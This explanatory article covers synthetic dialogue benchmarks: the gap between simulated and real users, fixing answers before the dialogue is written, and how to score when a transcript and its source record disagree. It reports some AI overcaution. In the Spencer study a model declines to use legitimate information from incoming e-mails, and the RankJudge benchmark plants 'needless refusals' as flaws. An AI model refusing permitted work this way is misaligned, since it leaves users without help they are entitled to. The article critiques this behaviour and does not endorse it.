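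The stilted style probably came more from writing turn by turn than from limited knowledge. In a third arrangement, two models took turns but could read each other's private information, and their dialogues sounded about as unnatural as those of the restricted pair. A developer may therefore be able to improve the style without giving the speakers more information. The single writer also distorted outcomes. Its characters always reached a deal when they haggled over a price, whereas the restricted models sometimes walked away. Current models would probably do better in both arrangements, but a dialogue may still read smoothly because its author knew how it would end.

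### Realism is a separate question

People wrote all the hypotheses in SNLI, and they still contain shortcut cues, so a realistic dialogue can contain them too. An artificial-sounding call can still fairly test whether a system can pick out a drug's name. Realism matters when a developer wants to claim that a system will do as well with real people as it does in the test.

Realism is difficult even to measure. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained to distinguish real technical-support chats from simulated ones. The classifiers recognised every conversation involving gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. When half the chats were real and half came from a much smaller model trained on the company's own conversations, the most accurate classifier still sorted 97.7% of them correctly, although human judges rated that model's chats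 almost as realistic as the real ones. The judges rated gpt-4o-mini the least realistic of the four simulators they compared, but nearly as coherent as real customers. A developer who reads a sample of dialogues and finds them coherent has therefore learned little about how realistic they are.

Automatic judges are not a good substitute. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users an average score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772. The paper attributes part of the gap to length, because the scoring rules reward follow-up questions and the simulated conversations had more of them.

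*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found consistent differences between people and simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how such differences affect scores on τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. They kept the agent and the 165 tasks fixed and compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people playing the same roles. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

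The simulators made the tasks easier partly by giving information away. They packed names, order numbers and dates into their messages, whereas people tended to start with a vague request. They were also more polite and complained less when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on these findings made some behaviours more human, but the simulator's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

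In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that similar average success rates can hide large differences between results with simulated customers and with people. They chose 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The agent's simulated average was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States. But at a given level of difficulty, the two rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

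Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably chance. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and an agent that sometimes completes a task may still fail it five times in a row. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

The agent's success rate depended on both the simulator and the people who took part. Across all 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among the American participants, the rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator also predicted results less well for the second group.

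A score with simulated users is therefore a poor estimate of the score with real users. But both studies may overstate the gap, because their participants were acting out written instructions. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of the failures they examined to the user when the user was a person, and 40.0% when it was a simulator. A real customer is less likely to forget what they wanted than a participant is to overlook a requirement in the instructions.

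Each study used one agent for its main comparison, so neither shows whether simulated users rank competing systems correctly, which is often what a developer wants to know. Both also tested live conversations, not finished transcripts. Over-informative speakers would probably make a transcript easier to summarise too, but that is an inference.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. A developer with fixed transcripts could run a similar check on a small sample of real calls, labelled under the same rules as the synthetic ones. If the careful system beats the guessing one on the synthetic calls but not on the real ones, the synthetic test is a poor basis for choosing between them.

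## Why do some benchmarks fix the answers before the dialogue is written?

People and models sometimes misread a finished transcript when they label it. *Answers-first construction* avoids this problem because the developer fixes the expected answers first, then writes a dialogue to match or has a model write one. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* traces the idea to datasets from 2018 and 2020, in which a program produced a labelled outline of each conversation and crowd workers only put it into natural sentences.

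### What developers gain

If a program picks "warfarin" from a list and stores it as the answer, nobody has to read the dialogue to find the answer, so misreading can't introduce errors. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2026) applies this to business documents. A program fills a database with invented landlords, tenants and rents, and only then produces the leases. One type of question asks for the total monthly rent from all of a landlord's leases. A database query gives the exact sum, whereas a labeller would have to find every lease and add up the rents correctly. Changing the program's random seed produces new leases and questions that no model can have memorised.

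Roig generates the leases from templates with varied wording and section order, not with a language model, so a lease can't omit the rent or include a second one. This makes the text less natural. Roig accepts that success on these documents doesn't guarantee success on real ones, and argues only that a system that fails on them will also fail on real ones. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) uses the same method and, like Roig, does so because models writing their own test data introduce systematic biases.

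A compromise is to let a model vary the templates. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a model to rephrase conversation templates, and a program later fills their blanks from a database. People check that each new version keeps the original meaning, and a program checks that every blank is still there. One checked template can produce many test items, so the manual checking takes little time.

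Fixing the answers first is especially useful when the evidence is scattered over a long history. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) generate months of office e-mail for testing question-answering systems. Their pipeline expands a short account of a project into tasks and then into a diary for each working day. A model writes questions and answers from the relevant diary entries, and the pipeline freezes them before it generates the e-mails, which may add details but must not change any answer. The researchers decided against letting simulated employees write to one another freely, partly because such exchanges wander and partly because nobody would then know the right answers. The largest of the four datasets covers a project with 25 people, 181 e-mails and 110 days. A labeller would have to piece each answer together from the e-mails, whereas the model that writes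 it needs only a few diary entries.

### Ground Truth First

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tests assistants that have to remember a user for weeks, and cites the LoCoMo audit as one reason for not extracting answers from finished conversations.

A seeded program first writes a script, which is a timeline of facts about an invented person. Each fact has the dates between which it is true, a class for how quickly such facts change, and a channel, which is a chat with the user, an e-mail the user sends or an e-mail the user receives from someone else. A language model then gets the facts for one event and writes the chat or e-mail. A checker looks for every planted fact in the text. If one is missing, the model tries again, and after repeated failures the text goes into the set with a warning. Another program creates the questions and answers from the script, never from the text.

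The dates allow the same question to have different answers at different times. For six users with nine-week histories, Spencer asked 108 questions after three, six and nine weeks. At week three, a memory system that kept a summary of limited length beat one that stored facts in a growing network, by 81.2% to 75.9%, but by week nine it trailed by 78.4% to 90.4%. A labeller working from the text would have had to work out the answers for each of the three dates.

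The last step is an open-book answerability test. A model receives all the finished chats and e-mails and tries every question. A second model checks the answers against the script, and Spencer discards any question the first model answered incorrectly. Of 220 questions, 215 passed.

The paper counts 383 validated questions and doesn't explain the difference. The numbers fit if the 220 are 20 questions for each of the 11 users that the program generated for the shorter histories. That would leave 168 questions with no reported pass rate, 60 for three users whom Spencer built by hand and 108 for the longer histories.

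In all five failures, the text contained evidence for the answer, but only in an e-mail from someone else, such as a relative, and the open-book model declined to state the e-mail's contents as fact. Spencer considers this good behaviour, because an assistant that accepts every incoming e-mail as true is easy to deceive. Whether the scripted answer is right therefore depends on a rule about whom to trust. With a rule such as "report what others claim and say who claimed it", the questions could have stayed in with reworded answers. Spencer acknowledges that, without these questions, a system can look safe partly by refusing to use legitimate information from other people.

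Spencer also acknowledges a gap in the checker, which confirms that the planted facts are present but doesn't look for facts that the writing model added. The open-book test caught one such addition, but it can miss others because a model can answer a question correctly even when the text contains something that isn't in the script. Spencer leaves a check for unsupported additions to future work.

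### Right about the script, wrong about the call

In the blood-thinner call, a detail the generator adds can make the answer key wrong. Suppose the script lists warfarin as the patient's current medicine, but the generator has her say, "I was on warfarin until the hospital changed it last week." A checker that searches for the drug's name will still find it, but the answer key, which matches the script, now wrongly lists warfarin as her current medicine.

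Source leakage returns when the generator omits a detail or words it vaguely, for example by writing "the blood thinner" when the answer key lists "warfarin". An answers-first design does nothing to prevent this, because it takes all its answers from the record.

The measure from the section on the guarantee shows how large the leak is. R is the record, T the transcript and Y the expected answer. H(Y | T) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the answer once someone has read the transcript. When the record alone determines the answer,

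I(R;Y | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | R,T) = H(Y | T)

because nothing about the answer is uncertain once the record is known. The leak is therefore exactly as large as the uncertainty that the transcript leaves. In the earlier example, half the charts list warfarin and half apixaban, and a quarter of the patients name their drug. The other three-quarters of the calls leave one bit of uncertainty each, so the answer key leaks 0.75 bits per call on average. The leak is zero only if every transcript settles its answer.

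### How often the text departs from the plan

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on unplanned content. The benchmark tests models that judge conversations. Each item has two conversations about the same document, and one of them contains a single flaw, such as a needless refusal or a contradiction of an earlier turn. The judge has to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn, and which of seven types of flaw it contains. The pipeline sets all three answers before it writes either conversation.

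A model then checks each pair in three stages. It knows the intended answers and has the document.

| Check | What it requires | Pairs left out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The outlines fit the intended flaw and the document | 1,194 |
| Adherence | The planned flaw appears in the planned turn and there are no others | 1,031 |
| Grounding | The document supports every factual claim outside the flawed turn | 821 |

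The grounding check tests for the kind of addition that Spencer's checker doesn't cover. It rejected 210 of the 1,031 pairs that had followed their outlines, about one in five. The rate for a short telephone call could be much lower, because each pair contains two whole conversations and the checking model may have been too strict. Even so, additions seem common enough that a developer should check for them.

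*DeepStress* (2026), which uses synthetic documents to test search agents, found a similar imbalance. Human annotators nearly always agreed that the documents meant to be non-factual were non-factual, but they also tended to judge documents meant to be factual as non-factual. A single mistake can make a document false, so it is easier to plant an error than to ensure that a document has none.

Tang and colleagues' checks also missed some faults. When they examined 120 of the remaining pairs themselves, they marked 17 (14%) as ambiguous or as not matching the intended answers. In an ambiguous pair, the flaw could belong to more than one type, so a judge could be marked wrong for an equally good answer. The true rate is uncertain. The main text describes a random sample, but the appendix says the annotators reviewed pairs already suspected of being faulty, which would make 14% an overestimate.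 The annotators could also see the intended answers, which may have made them more likely to accept those answers.

Checking also changed the mix of items, although control over the mix is one of the main reasons to fix answers first. Only 34 of the 174 pairs meant to contain a disorganised answer passed all three checks, compared with 145 of the 171 meant to contain a needless refusal. Disorganisation, unlike refusal, is a matter of degree, and many of the rejected answers were too clear to count as disorganised.

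A fixed answer also does not remove the influence of the model that writes the text. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and it ranked second of 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 barely changed. A developer who wants to compare a model with its rivals should therefore have a different model write the conversations.

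### Parts that have to agree

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) seems to argue against separation. It tests voice agents that handle telephone requests such as rebooking a flight. Each of its 213 scenarios includes a caller's goal, a database and the state the database should be in after a successful call. A program compares the actual final state with the expected one and counts any wrong, missing or extra change as a failure.

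Bogavelli and colleagues argue that the goal, the database and the expected state have to be generated together. If separate steps produced them, the caller might ask for a flight that isn't in the database. They call such faults "silent inconsistencies" because the agent's score would be wrong without any visible error.

Fixing the answers first is compatible with keeping a labeller away from the source record. The agent can search the database during the call, so the database is not privileged information, and the expected state describes what the agent should do, not what the caller said. The argument is about keeping the parts of a specification consistent. Generating them together helps but doesn't ensure consistency, since a model can contradict itself within a single output. A program could catch a flight missing from the database by looking it up.

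Bogavelli and colleagues supplemented joint generation with human review and model testing. Between 7 and 11 people per subject area reviewed the scenarios, checking among other things that each goal allowed exactly one correct outcome. Three leading models then attempted a text-only version. Whenever a model scored zero, the team investigated whether the model or the scenario was at fault. They kept only scenarios that at least one model could complete.

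A live conversation can still depart from a sound plan. If the simulated caller accepts a later flight than the goal allows, the expected final state no longer fits the call. In tests with four agents, Bogavelli and colleagues had to repeat 12.0% of the conversations because the simulated caller made errors, almost always by departing from its instructions. Developers have to check for such errors on every run of a live test, but only once for a fixed transcript.

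### Planning what the speakers will reveal

Source leakage is less likely if the fixed answers describe the planned conversation instead of the patient, as they do for the German clinical dialogues in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*. A field in the record can mark a topic as never raised, raised without a clear answer, or not applicable. The generator must leave out topics marked as never raised and include everything else. A record for the blood-thinner call could then have "name not given" for the blood thinner and "not discussed" for blood pressure, and the answer key would be right as long as the dialogue matched the record.

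The model that writes the dialogue may not follow its instructions, which also allow it to convey facts implicitly, so an answer can be less clear in the dialogue than in the record. The paper's automatic checks cover the record and the plan, not the finished dialogue. For their test set, the researchers had people act out 28 generated scripts, then corrected the transcripts and records by hand. The paper recommends generating the record first whenever a task's output is a structured record. That is persuasive for training data, which can tolerate some wrong labels, but the hand-corrected test set suggests that a benchmark also needs correction by hand.

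In *AnchorSIPS*, Oliveira, Fong and colleagues (2026) give the generator less freedom. They created 10,000 interviews that screen for the risk of psychosis. A program uses a hidden case sheet to fix every label and all the interviewer's questions, and a language model only words the patient's replies, one at a time. Another program checks the replies, for example to confirm that a planned denial is still a denial. A repair step can rewrite a faulty reply but can't change a label. Each label is linked to the turns that support it.

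A reply can pass these checks and still be weak evidence. Patients are deliberately vague in 35.1% of the interviews and guarded in 30.6%. Oliveira and colleagues therefore asked three experienced reviewers whether the cited passages supported the labels in 15 records. The reviewers usually thought so, especially on whether a symptom was distressing or had worsened. They were less sure about its effect on daily life and about whether the evidence ruled out other explanations, which is hard to show in a short excerpt. Any two reviewers gave the same rating (yes, partly or no) only 57.0% of the time. The audit was also very small, and the reviewers saw the intended decisions, so it is modest evidence that the passages support the labels.

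Making a message deliberately vague is safer if the expected answer is changed to match. *SAP* (2026) generates dialogues in which an assistant uses software tools. It fixes the tool calls and their results first, then has a model write the messages. In some dialogues it replaces a value in the user's message with a vague phrase and removes the expected tool call for that turn, so that the right response is to ask for the missing value. An extra turn then supplies the value and restores the call. In a live version of the blood-thinner test, the expected response at turn five would be to ask which drug the patient means, and "warfarin" would become the answer at turn twelve, when she reads it from the box.

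### Confirming a fixed answer from the transcript

A developer can combine the two designs by fixing the answers first and then having a reader confirm them from the transcript alone. The reader, who can be a person or a model in a fresh call, receives the transcript, the question and the labelling rules, but not the expected answer. The reader must be allowed to reply that the transcript doesn't contain the answer, and should quote the words that support any answer given. The item passes if the reader's answer matches the fixed one. If they differ, the developer needs to investigate, because the reader may have made a mistake or the dialogue may have departed from the script.

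Spencer's open-book test is close to this design. Both let lucky guesses through, as discarding labels that disagree with the chart does. Let f be the share of items whose transcript doesn't support the fixed answer, g the chance that the reader gives that answer anyway, and s the chance that it gives the fixed answer when the transcript does support it. Among the items that pass, the share with unsupported answers is

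fg / (fg + (1 − f)s)

The table uses invented rates, with f at 10% and s at 95%.

| What the reader does when the patient says only "the blood thinner" | g | Unsupported answers among items that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses warfarin, which the script uses in 80% of these calls | 80% | 8.6% |
| Guesses between two drugs that the script uses equally often | 50% | 5.5% |
| Guesses among ten drugs that the script uses equally often | 10% | 1.2% |
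| Answers "name not given" | 0% | 0% |

In the first case the test removes very little. The developer can improve it without changing the reader by having the script choose evenly from a long list of drugs. This makes lucky guesses rare, though it also makes the patients less typical. Names and amounts that a program invents, like those in Roig's leases, are even harder to guess. Requiring a quotation also helps, because a reader that guessed "warfarin" has no words to quote.

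At these rates, the test also loses 45 of every 900 supported items because the reader fails them, and they are likely to be the hardest ones. This matters most for long histories, where a question may be difficult because the evidence is scattered. The developer can help the reader by supplying only the passages that are supposed to contain the answer, but a separate search of the whole history is then necessary because a later message may contradict those passages.

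Sutradhar and colleagues' pipeline links each answer to individual sentences, as such a check requires. However, its index contains sentences from the hidden diaries as well as the e-mails, and only a link to an e-mail shows that a system could have found the fact. A system would lose marks for any detail in a fixed answer that no e-mail mentions, which could partly explain why the two systems they tested had average completeness scores of only 0.41 to 0.67 across the four datasets. Sutradhar and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of gathering scattered evidence, which is probably a large part of the explanation.

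### Choosing an approach

The choice depends mainly on whether a specification can determine the right answer or whether it depends on how the speakers put things.

| Task | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and facts that change over weeks | Answers first | A program can compute the answer for any date |
| Tool calls and changes to a database | Answers first | A program can check the result exactly |
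| Spotting a rare mistake or broken rule | Answers first, with a search for unplanned mistakes | Few examples would occur by chance |
| Recording what a patient said | Transcript-only labelling | Vague wording changes the right answer |
| Judging tone or how clear an answer is | Transcript-only labelling by several people | A plan can't determine how the text comes across |

One benchmark can use both approaches. For the blood-thinner call, the script could supply the date of the next appointment, because a reader can easily confirm it. A labeller who sees only the transcript could write the medication list, because the difference between "warfarin" and "the blood thinner" matters there.

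## Which answer is right when the dialogue and the source record disagree?

When a generated dialogue and its source record disagree, the right answer depends on how they differ and on what the test is supposed to measure. A mismatch doesn't show that either document is wrong, since the two rarely match fact for fact, whether the developer labels the dialogue afterwards or fixes the answers first.

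### Four kinds of mismatch

The chart in the blood-thinner example lists warfarin, metformin and lisinopril as current medicines. The original call leaves out one of these and mentions another only vaguely. Two extra lines from the patient would add one invented fact and one that the chart contradicts.

| Mismatch | How the dialogue differs from the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Nobody mentions a fact in the record | Lisinopril never comes up |
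| Blurred | A speaker gives a vaguer version of the fact | "The blood thinner" instead of warfarin |
| Invented | A speaker states a fact that the record neither supports nor rules out | The patient says she also takes a daily aspirin |
| Contradicted | A speaker states something that the record rules out | The patient says she stopped metformin in the spring |

Researchers differ on whether to count a fact as an error when the source doesn't mention it. *PatientHub* (2026), a framework for simulating therapy clients, has a model check whether a rewritten client profile is faithful to its source. The model may report a contradiction only if the source explicitly asserts the opposite. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, penalises any clinically significant finding or treatment that is absent from the case but presented as established. The aspirin would pass the first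 rule but fail the second. A figure for "consistency with the record" therefore means little unless the researchers say how they treat facts that the record doesn't mention.

### How often simulated patients depart from the record

Published error rates are low, but most of them count only contradictions.

In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) built simulated patients from hospital records to test a diagnostic system. Three annotators independently compared all 265 patient turns in 45 dialogues with the patients' profiles and found that two turns (0.75%) contradicted the profile. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.7%.

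The audit was meant to measure the risk of fabricated answers, but it misses fabrications that don't contradict the patient's profile. If a profile doesn't mention aspirin, for example, the audit won't count a simulated patient's false claim to take it. The audit doesn't count blurring either, which is reasonable here because Won and colleagues instructed the simulator to be vague about symptoms, including where they were and when they began.

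The rate also depends on the unit counted. If the two contradictions were in different dialogues, 4.4% of the dialogues contained one, and a single false statement can spoil a test item. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which simulates users who ask an AI agent for changes to software, shows a smaller effect of the same kind. Human raters found no fault in 99.1% of the simulated user's turns, but in only 97.5% of whole dialogues.

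*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three models to judge the patient simulator in its benchmark of online consultations. A reply counts as correct if the judge can check at least one of its claims against the record and none of the checkable claims contradicts the record. Average accuracy was 97.89% according to GPT-6.1 Sol, 98.93% according to Claude Opus 5.5 and 99.54% according to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The implied error rates differ more than fourfold, and the lowest comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also played the patient.

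This measure leaves out unrecorded facts and replies with nothing to compare, so it would not count the aspirin. "The blood thinner" would also pass, because it doesn't contradict "warfarin". The simulator may also deliberately invent a small, plausible detail when it would be absurd for a patient not to know it. A second score measures whether the conversation completed the planned questions and disclosures, which reveals some omissions. It ranged from 98.33% to 99.33%, but it doesn't cover facts outside the plan.

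Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, ran a test that can detect some inventions. They turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records and simulated a consultation from each. To choose a model for the patient, they generated 100 dialogues (600 turns) with each of three candidates and scored the reply to every question from the doctor. There were three rules:

- If the record contains the answer, the patient's reply must be consistent with it.
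- If the record doesn't contain the answer, the patient must say that they don't know.
- If the doctor asks about a symptom that is absent from the record, the patient must say "No".

DeepSeek-Chat scored highest or close to it with each of three models playing the doctor. The second rule catches a patient who makes up an answer. But the test can't detect that a fact is missing if the doctor never asks about it, and the rules don't cover facts that the patient volunteers.

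The third rule also conflicts with the patient's instructions, which are to answer "I am not sure about that" when asked about a symptom missing from the report. Under the rule, following those instructions is marked wrong and saying "No" is marked right, even though the record may not support the denial. Assuming that a missing symptom is absent is fairly safe in an exam case, because the writer usually includes the symptoms that matter. In a real chart, the symptom may be missing only because nobody asked about it.

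*MentalHospital* (2026) tests more directly whether simulated psychiatric patients invent facts. It covers 20 cases and asks each patient 12 prepared questions, some with a false premise. In the blood-thinner example, such a question might be "How long have you been taking aspirin?" One of its measures, evidence precision, is the share of the patient's clinical statements that the record supports, so every invented fact lowers the score.

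| Measure | Omitted | Blurred | Invented | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by Won and colleagues | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Factual accuracy in Zhu and colleagues | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Three rules in Mohamed and colleagues | Misses it if nobody asks | Probably misses it | Finds it only in answer to a question | Finds it in answer to a question |
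| Evidence precision in *MentalHospital* | Misses it | Probably misses it | Finds it | Finds it |

In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations with simulated general-practice patients and judged 96.9% of the patient turns consistent with the record. The remaining 3.1% is about four times the error rate that Won and colleagues found, which was below 1%. Half of these conversations used deliberately difficult patients, such as confused ones, which may explain part of the difference.

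Omissions can be the largest group of errors when researchers count them. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) simulates users who need information from a hospital database. In 41.8% of the user errors that forced a conversation to be rerun, the simulated user failed to give a required detail, and in another 19.5% it ended the conversation before revealing everything. A program that searches for planted facts, like Spencer's, can catch such omissions. A model asked to judge the text may miss them, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports "omission blindness" in models that check clinical notes.

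The benchmark's scores don't reliably reveal these faults in the simulated user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the simulated user, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the user failed a separate check of how faithfully it played its role. The most common fault was giving information too early, but this lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 percentage points, compared with 52 points when the user departed from its goal. A fact revealed too early may still match the source record, so finding this fault requires tracking when each fact appears.

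### Tracing each fact to a turn

*ELICITED*, the benchmark of emergency triage conversations, keeps such a record for 4,041 dialogues. It first divides each patient's record into facts the clinician can see at the start and facts the patient can report. Some facts, such as earlier diagnoses, can be in both groups. Neither speaker sees the urgency level the hospital assigned or anything that happened after triage.

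As the conversation proceeds, a verifier breaks the speakers' statements into single facts and looks for each one in the record. For every fact it accepts, it stores an identifier, the source entry, the speaker and the turn, where a turn is one question and its answer. The facts that have come up by any point follow from three formulas:

Z₀ = ∅

ΔZₜ = ΔZₜᶜ ∪ ΔZₜᴾ

Zₜ = Zₜ₋₁ ∪ ΔZₜ

Zₜ is the set of facts from the record that the clinician (C) or the patient (P) has stated by the end of turn t. It starts empty (∅). ΔZₜ is the set of facts first stated in turn t, and the union (∪) adds them to the facts from earlier turns.

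In *ELICITED*'s example, the patient reports nausea and abdominal discomfort at turn 1. Turn 2 adds a heart rate of 102 and a pain score of 6, and turn 3 adds high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The patient doesn't name metformin, lisinopril and aspirin until turn 4. Z₃ therefore contains no medicines, and a medication list due after turn 3 should be empty.

The records contain an average of 7.27 medication facts per visit, of which the patients disclosed 39.7%. An answer key copied from the records would therefore include more than four medication facts per visit that nobody had mentioned.

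However, Zₜ leaves out anything the speakers say that the record doesn't support. If aspirin appears in the transcript but not in the record, a system that correctly reports it gets no credit. The set also only grows, so if the patient mentions metformin at turn 4 and says at turn 8 that she stopped taking it in the spring, metformin stays in the set. A medication list needs an extra rule for removing it.

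Because the verifier can see the record, it could also match "the blood thinner" to the chart's entry for warfarin and add the drug's name too early. The published example contains a mild case of this. The patient says "type 2 diabetes", and the matching diagnosis code, E11.9, stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. The code is harmless as a link to the source, but an answer key that printed its full description would include a claim the patient never made. A labeller who has only the transcript could check the wording of each fact before it goes into the key.

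### Choosing the reference by task

When the task is to summarise a conversation or extract facts from it, the transcript is the reference. If the patient in the blood-thinner call adds the two extra lines, the right note includes the aspirin and records that she says she has stopped metformin, whether or not she really has.

Scoring the notes against the record here would penalize accurate ones. *AI Consilium* gives a report no points for factual accuracy if a fabricated fact affects its diagnosis or treatment plan. That rule is reasonable when a model gives an opinion on a written case. But if a developer applied it to notes of the call and compared them with the chart, a system could get zero for correctly reporting the aspirin, which the simulated patient made up.

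In a test of diagnosis, the correct answer can be the patient's actual condition, which doesn't depend on what she says. Suppose the chart records internal bleeding caused by too much warfarin, but in the transcript the patient says only that she feels tired. The diagnosis in the record is still right, but nobody could reach it from the transcript, so the item is unanswerable. Similarly, Bogavelli and colleagues count a live call as corrupted if the simulated caller doesn't give the agent information it needs, because the agent can't reasonably be expected to succeed.

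Information missing from a live consultation can reflect a weakness in the doctor, who could have asked for it, rather than a flaw in the test. Mohamed and colleagues found that models' diagnostic accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower after a consultation than when they worked from the structured record. GPT-4o's accuracy, for instance, fell from 67% to 32%. The models' questions covered only 10% to 37% of the record's fields. But if a developer saved one of these consultations as a fixed test for another system, the missing information would make the item unfair, because that system couldn't ask for it.

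An invented symptom can damage a test of diagnosis more than an omission can. It may make a different illness the best explanation of the conversation, so a system that reasons well will give an answer that doesn't match the key. The developer has to correct the dialogue or remove the item, because changing the key to the other illness would reward a diagnosis that the rest of the case wasn't designed to support.

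Testing whether a system notices conflicts between a conversation and a chart requires both documents. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, built 243 such scenarios for AI health-coaching agents. The program Synthea generated medical histories for 26 patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to write the scenarios and conversations. In one scenario, a patient reports having stopped lisinopril a few days ago because of dizziness, but the chart lists an active prescription. The expected result is a warning about the conflict. This label is correct whether the chart is out of date or the patient is mistaken, because it records only that the two disagree.

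Pugh and colleagues used the separated design for part of their answer key. A model call with no access to the chart read each conversation and wrote down the facts that a coach should remember. Two practitioners with clinical backgrounds checked 104 of these facts and rated none inaccurate. The system under test compares each remembered fact with the chart and classifies it as an agreement, a contradiction, a gap (the patient reports something clinically relevant that the chart lacks) or not clinically relevant. The aspirin would be a gap and the stopped metformin a contradiction. There is no class for omissions, because the comparison starts from what the patient said.

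GPT-4o detected 84.4% of the planned discrepancies when it was given the reference facts, but 70.8% when it had to extract the facts from the conversation itself. In one failure, a patient whose chart lists a peanut allergy talks about trying a peanut butter bar and denies having any major allergy. The system extracted only that the patient was considering a snack such as a protein bar, which did not conflict with the chart.

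The labels for the discrepancies are less reliable, because the pipeline set them when it planned the scenarios. If the generator had left out the words "peanut butter" and the denial, the answer key would still have listed a warning as the correct response. A developer could avoid this by having one labeller list what the patient said and another list what the chart contains, and comparing the lists only afterwards. A model also rated how serious each discrepancy was, and Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that no clinician reviewed those ratings.

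### Two labels for each fact

A developer who wants to use the same dialogues for several tasks can give each fact two labels, "true in the record" and "supported by the transcript". The second label needs a labeller who hasn't seen the record.

Suppose a system reads only the transcripts and has to accept or reject 100 facts. The numbers in this example are made up.

| True in the record | Supported by the transcript | Facts | Accepted by the system | Right by the record label | Right by the transcript label |
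|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| No | No | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **71** | **68** | **91** |

The same answers from the system score 68% by the record label and 91% by the transcript label. The whole difference comes from the 35 facts in the second and third rows, where the labels disagree. If the task is to report what the patients said, 91% is the right score. The 68% is much lower mainly because, under the record label, the system is wrong to reject 20 facts that nobody had mentioned.

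The separate rows are more informative than either total. In the second row, the system accepted five facts without support, which a developer of a note-taking tool would want to investigate. Discarding the 35 facts on which the labels disagree can also bias the test, because those five errors would disappear from the results and the system would score 62 out of 65 by both labels.

When the dialogue states a fact less precisely than the record, the fact needs two entries. "She takes a blood thinner" is true in the record and supported by the transcript, while "she takes warfarin" is true in the record but not supported by the transcript. Replacing "No" in the first column with "ruled out" and "not recorded" also helps. Otherwise the invented aspirin and the contradicted metformin get the same label, and a test of conflict detection needs to distinguish them.

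### When software wrote the record

Using a record as the standard is harder to justify if software wrote the record. AI scribes are programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and *One note in three* (2026) checked notes from three that were already in use. In one consultation, the patient recalled that their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was about 7.7%, but the note gave 7.0% with no sign of uncertainty. In another, the patient's first name was inaudible and the scribe supplied one.

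If a developer uses the first of these notes to score other scribes on the same recording, the test is circular. A scribe gets the mark for repeating 7.0% and loses it for correctly writing "about 7.7%".

In *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins*, Brens, Meng and colleagues (2026) study software that converts clinical notes into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. An earlier draft used program-generated FHIR records as the correct answers, which they now describe as circular. The revised plan uses 20 notes that the researchers checked themselves, along with measures that don't depend on a single set of answers. One of these is the official FHIR validator, which checks whether a record has the right structure. This avoids the circularity but can't establish accuracy, since a record with an HbA1c of 7.0% is as valid in form as one with 7.7%. The hand-checked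 notes are more useful for finding such errors, but there are only 20, and the researchers acknowledge that their own agreement is no substitute for an expert's review.

Software can help produce a record without making the test circular if people check the result against an independent source. Mohamed and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the structured records for their consultations from exam questions, and three resident physicians then checked the records against those questions. Their check was especially important because GPT-4o also played one of the doctors being tested and judged whether the diagnoses were correct. The physicians were correcting completed records and may have missed some errors, but they had a source that GPT-4o had not written.

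An error in the record does less harm when a developer uses the record only to write a new dialogue. If the generator copies a scribe's mistake from the note and has an invented patient say that her HbA1c is 7.0%, then 7.0% is the right answer for a summary of that dialogue, because she has no real result for it to contradict. When a test scores systems against the record itself, the error can make the scores wrong, so somebody needs to check the record against the original recording, the laboratory result or another source that the software didn't produce.
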